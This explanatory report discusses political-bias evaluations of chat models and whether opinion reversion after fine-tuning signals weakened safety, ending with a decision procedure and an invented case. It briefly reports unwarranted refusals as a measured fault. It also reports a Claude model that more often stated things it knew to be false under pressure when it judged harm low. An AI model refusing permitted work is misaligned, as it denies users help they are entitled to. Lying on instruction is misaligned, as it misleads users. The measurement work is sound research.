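OpenAI and Anthropic aim for political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts covering 100 topics from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 scores each response from 0 to 1 for bias, looking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The highest scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's own scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'.

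Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Each of the test's 1,350 pairs of prompts contains the same request written from opposite sides, and a Claude model grades the responses. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

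Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. In Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, says that Anthropic reported 99% in October for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The site also tested Sonnet and Haiku, using a judge from another developer, which rated 34 to 36 of 36 pairs even-handed. That test is too small to confirm 99%, since even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

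The choice of grader also matters. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. People's judgments are a useful outside check. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

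Neither Anthropic's test nor OpenAI's measures reversion. A model could lean heavily to one side on survey questions and still score well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both sides. On OpenAI's test, a model that states opinions as its own scores worse, even if those opinions match the public's exactly.

Suppose a chat model describes all three positions on car-free streets in every answer. After further training, each answer argues for just one position, and the share of answers arguing for each position matches the share of residents who hold it. The table shows how this change rates under each standard.

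| Standard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism, within each answer | Met | Not met |
| Distributional pluralism, for the city's residents | Not met | Met |
| Steerable pluralism | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenAI's rule against stating personal opinions | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic's even-handedness | Met | Depends on how it handles opposed requests |

Users also rarely ask a model for its political choices. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 conversations from one week, reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. A shift in survey answers therefore matters to most users only if it also changes how the model explains an issue or helps with a task.

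### Why reversion could be a warning

A change in a model's opinions might be a sign that other trained behavior is wearing off, and it is easy to measure from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Safety failures are harder to measure because they are rare. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall in refusals from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 harmful requests to each checkpoint, even if every request has the same chance of being refused.

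Fine-tuning data may also be less likely to preserve a model's opinions than its refusals. A company that fine-tunes a chat model may include examples of refusals, which would keep the refusal score high even if the other effects of post-training had weakened. It has little reason to include answers to survey questions. If those answers drift back toward the base model's although nothing in the new data concerns them, that suggests the effects of post-training have weakened generally.

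Bach and colleagues' results with harmless fine-tuning fit this account.

The argument that reversion means worse alignment assumes that a model's trained opinions and its safety behavior weaken together, and they may not. Developers train refusals, honesty and a neutral tone with different examples. Even two kinds of safety behavior can diverge, as refusals and truthfulness did when Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code.

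### Why opinions can return while safety holds

A model can take more varied positions on taxes or immigration and still refuse to help with a weapon, admit when it does not know something and get its facts right. Graham and colleagues' economics copies of GPT-4.1 kept their math scores while their opinions shifted. But these copies did not revert, so they show only that opinions can shift a lot without reducing accuracy.

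A model can also become more politically even-handed while getting worse in other ways that the political score alone would not show. Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. However, it did better than Mythos 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behavior.

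Human opinion is also a poor standard of right and wrong. In the 1950s, most white Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people. A model that matched a poll from that time would have told most users that such marriages were wrong, and training it to disagree with the poll would have improved it.

Public opinion can be wrong about facts too. Suppose 30% of adults believe that a safe vaccine causes a disease. A model that matched this distribution of beliefs would mislead three users in ten. Such questions have a correct answer in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, so pluralism does not apply to them. Researchers should therefore count a return toward the public's answers as a loss of accuracy.

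### Training models toward survey answers

Deliberately training a model to match survey respondents tests whether its opinions can become more human without damaging anything else. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset for such training that contains 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans. Each prompt named a group and included a question. The training minimized KL(people‖model), which penalizes a model heavily for giving little probability to an answer that many people chose.

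They trained four base models and tested them on OpinionQA, whose survey waves they had kept out of the training data. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from each group's real answers.

| Base model | Best prompt, no training | After training | Reducible gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 47% |
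| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 41% |

An even split would have a distance of 0.178, barely worse than the two Llama 2 models before training. Resampling the human respondents gave a distance of 0.031, so no model could be expected to do better. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the share of each model's initial gap above 0.031 that training closed. Suh and colleagues report an overall reduction in distance of 32% to 46%, but the averages in their table give 32% to 40%.

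The training also made Llama 2 7B easier to steer. Before it, the model's answers did not follow the real pattern of disagreement between people with different levels of education. Afterwards they resembled that pattern, even for four education groups that were not in the training data. A chat model built on a base model like Llama 2 7B could therefore regain variety by reverting to the base model without representing particular groups any better.

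In their main experiments, Suh and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted opinions, not refusals, honesty or general accuracy. They also started from base models, which have little safety training to lose.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* comes closer to the test needed here because it started from a chat model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Training on 70% of the OpinionQA questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. But choosing one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17 without any training, so about half of the improvement may come from flattening the model's answer probabilities. Training on one topic, such as religion or the environment, also moved the model's answers closer to people's on nearly all the other topics,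 though flattening could explain much of that too.

The study did check some other behavior. The trained model got fewer questions right in nearly all of the 15 subjects plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The author suggests this happened because the model had learned to spread probability across answer letters, while each MMLU question has only one right letter. If so, the lower scores may not mean that the model lost knowledge. The author also compared free-text responses to eight prompts, with 100 responses to each, and saw no difference between the original and trained models. The prompts included ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, so the training had changed the model's survey answers without visibly changing its free-text responses.

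A second experiment trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer prompts such as what people read besides books. This raised its MMLU score but damaged its writing. The model told jokes without punchlines and left about one in three stories unfinished, probably because the training answers were a few words long and taught it to stop early. In both experiments, the side effects seem to have come more from the format of the training answers than from how human the model's opinions became.

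The study shows that a chat model can move closer to survey respondents and remain coherent. It did not compare the trained model with its base model, and it did not test refusals or honesty, so it does not show that the model remains safe. Running a set of harmful requests and an honesty test on the original and trained models would fill that gap with little extra work.

Even a good result would not settle whether reversion is a useful warning of worse alignment. Deliberate training can show that a model's opinions and safety can change independently, but not how often they do when a company fine-tunes a model for some other purpose.

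### What would validate the signal

To use reversion as a warning, researchers would have to show that it predicts separate safety measures across many fine-tuned models. It would also have to predict them better than the total distance between the fine-tuned model's opinions and the original chat model's. Heavier fine-tuning tends to change everything more, so opinions and refusals could shift together even if the direction of the opinion shift were unrelated to safety.

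Let *R* be the reversion share, *M* the total movement and *S* the fall in a safety score. The partial correlation between *R* and *S* removes what both share with *M*:

*r*(*R*,*S* | *M*) = [*r*(*R*,*S*) − *r*(*R*,*M*) *r*(*S*,*M*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*R*,*M*)²)(1 − *r*(*S*,*M*)²)].

Suppose reversion has a correlation of 0.5 with the fall in safety, and total movement has a correlation of 0.7 with reversion and 0.6 with the fall in safety. After controlling for total movement, the partial correlation between reversion and the fall in safety is only 0.14. Reversion then explains about 2% of the variation in the fall in safety that total movement leaves unexplained.

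Detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 50 independent fine-tuned models, while detecting one of 0.14 takes about 400. These models should be fine-tuned from several chat models with public base models, using many kinds of training data, including some that move opinions away from the base model. The researchers should also control for changes in entropy and check the predictions on model families they did not use for fitting. They should analyze refusals, honesty and accuracy separately, since these can move in different directions.

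None of the fine-tuning studies discussed so far has shown this. Bach and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it can't separate the two explanations because, in both of their chat models, the three training samples rank in the same order on closeness to the base model, distance from the original chat model and damage to safety. The study also measured closeness on general text rather than on opinions.

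Even if reversion is validated as a signal of worse alignment, it could still raise many false alarms. Suppose 10% of fine-tuning runs damage safety, and reversion flags 80% of those runs but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 runs, it would flag eight damaged models and 18 sound ones. Since most flagged models would be sound, a flag would be a good reason to run larger safety tests but not enough to reject a model.

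### A decision procedure

1. **State the goal before measuring.** Decide whether the model should match a population, present the range of reasonable views, take on requested perspectives or stay neutral. If it should match a population, name it.
2. **Confirm the reversion.** Check it against noise, flattening and the other patterns in the diagnostic table.
3. **Separate the factual questions.** Score answers to questions with a correct answer for accuracy, however many people get them wrong.
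4. **Test the goal directly.** A smaller gap to the base model doesn't show that a model matches people, covers more views or has become less neutral.
5. **Test safety separately.** Compare refusals, honesty and accuracy with the original chat model's, and decide in advance how large a fall would matter.
6. **Combine the results as in the table.**

| | Safety holds | Safety falls | Safety tests too small to tell |
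|---|---|---|---|
| Goal for opinions met | Accept the change | Reject the model, however human its opinions are | Run larger tests |
| Goal for opinions not met | Correct the opinions, but don't describe the change as lost safety | Reject the model and look for a common cause | Correct the opinions and run larger tests |

The final table does not include reversion. Until someone validates reversion as a signal of worse alignment, it can help researchers decide what to test, but it should not override the results of those tests.

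### A case in which opinions revert and safety holds

In this invented case, a polling firm fine-tunes a chat model on 20,000 interview transcripts to test draft questionnaires. The base model is public. The firm wants the model to match the opinions of US adults, and decides in advance to accept a drop of at most two points in refusals and three points in honesty or accuracy.

| | Original chat model | After fine-tuning |
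|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance to the base model | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Total variation distance to US adults | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 1,000 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Honest answers under pressure, out of 2,000 | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly, out of 10,000 | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Answers to political questions that state a personal opinion | 3% | 28% |

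The reversion share is 0.45. Mixing the original model's answers with a uniform distribution can raise the share to at most 0.26, so flattening alone does not explain the reversion. The model has also moved 11 points closer to the public, as the firm wanted.

The safety scores have fallen slightly, but by less than the firm's limits. The 90% confidence intervals for the changes run from −1.7 to +0.9 points for refusals, −2.2 to +1.2 for honesty and −1.3 to +0.9 for accuracy. With only 200 harmful requests, the interval for refusals would have run from about −3.3 to +2.5, and the firm would have had to test further.

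The firm can use the model for its questionnaires, but it should first put some of the harmful requests inside interview transcripts to check for damage that appears only in that context.

If the firm then wanted to offer the same model as a public assistant that stays neutral on politics, it would have to judge the model's opinions differently. More than a quarter of its answers to political questions now state an opinion as its own, so the model would fail that goal even though its safety scores hadn't changed.
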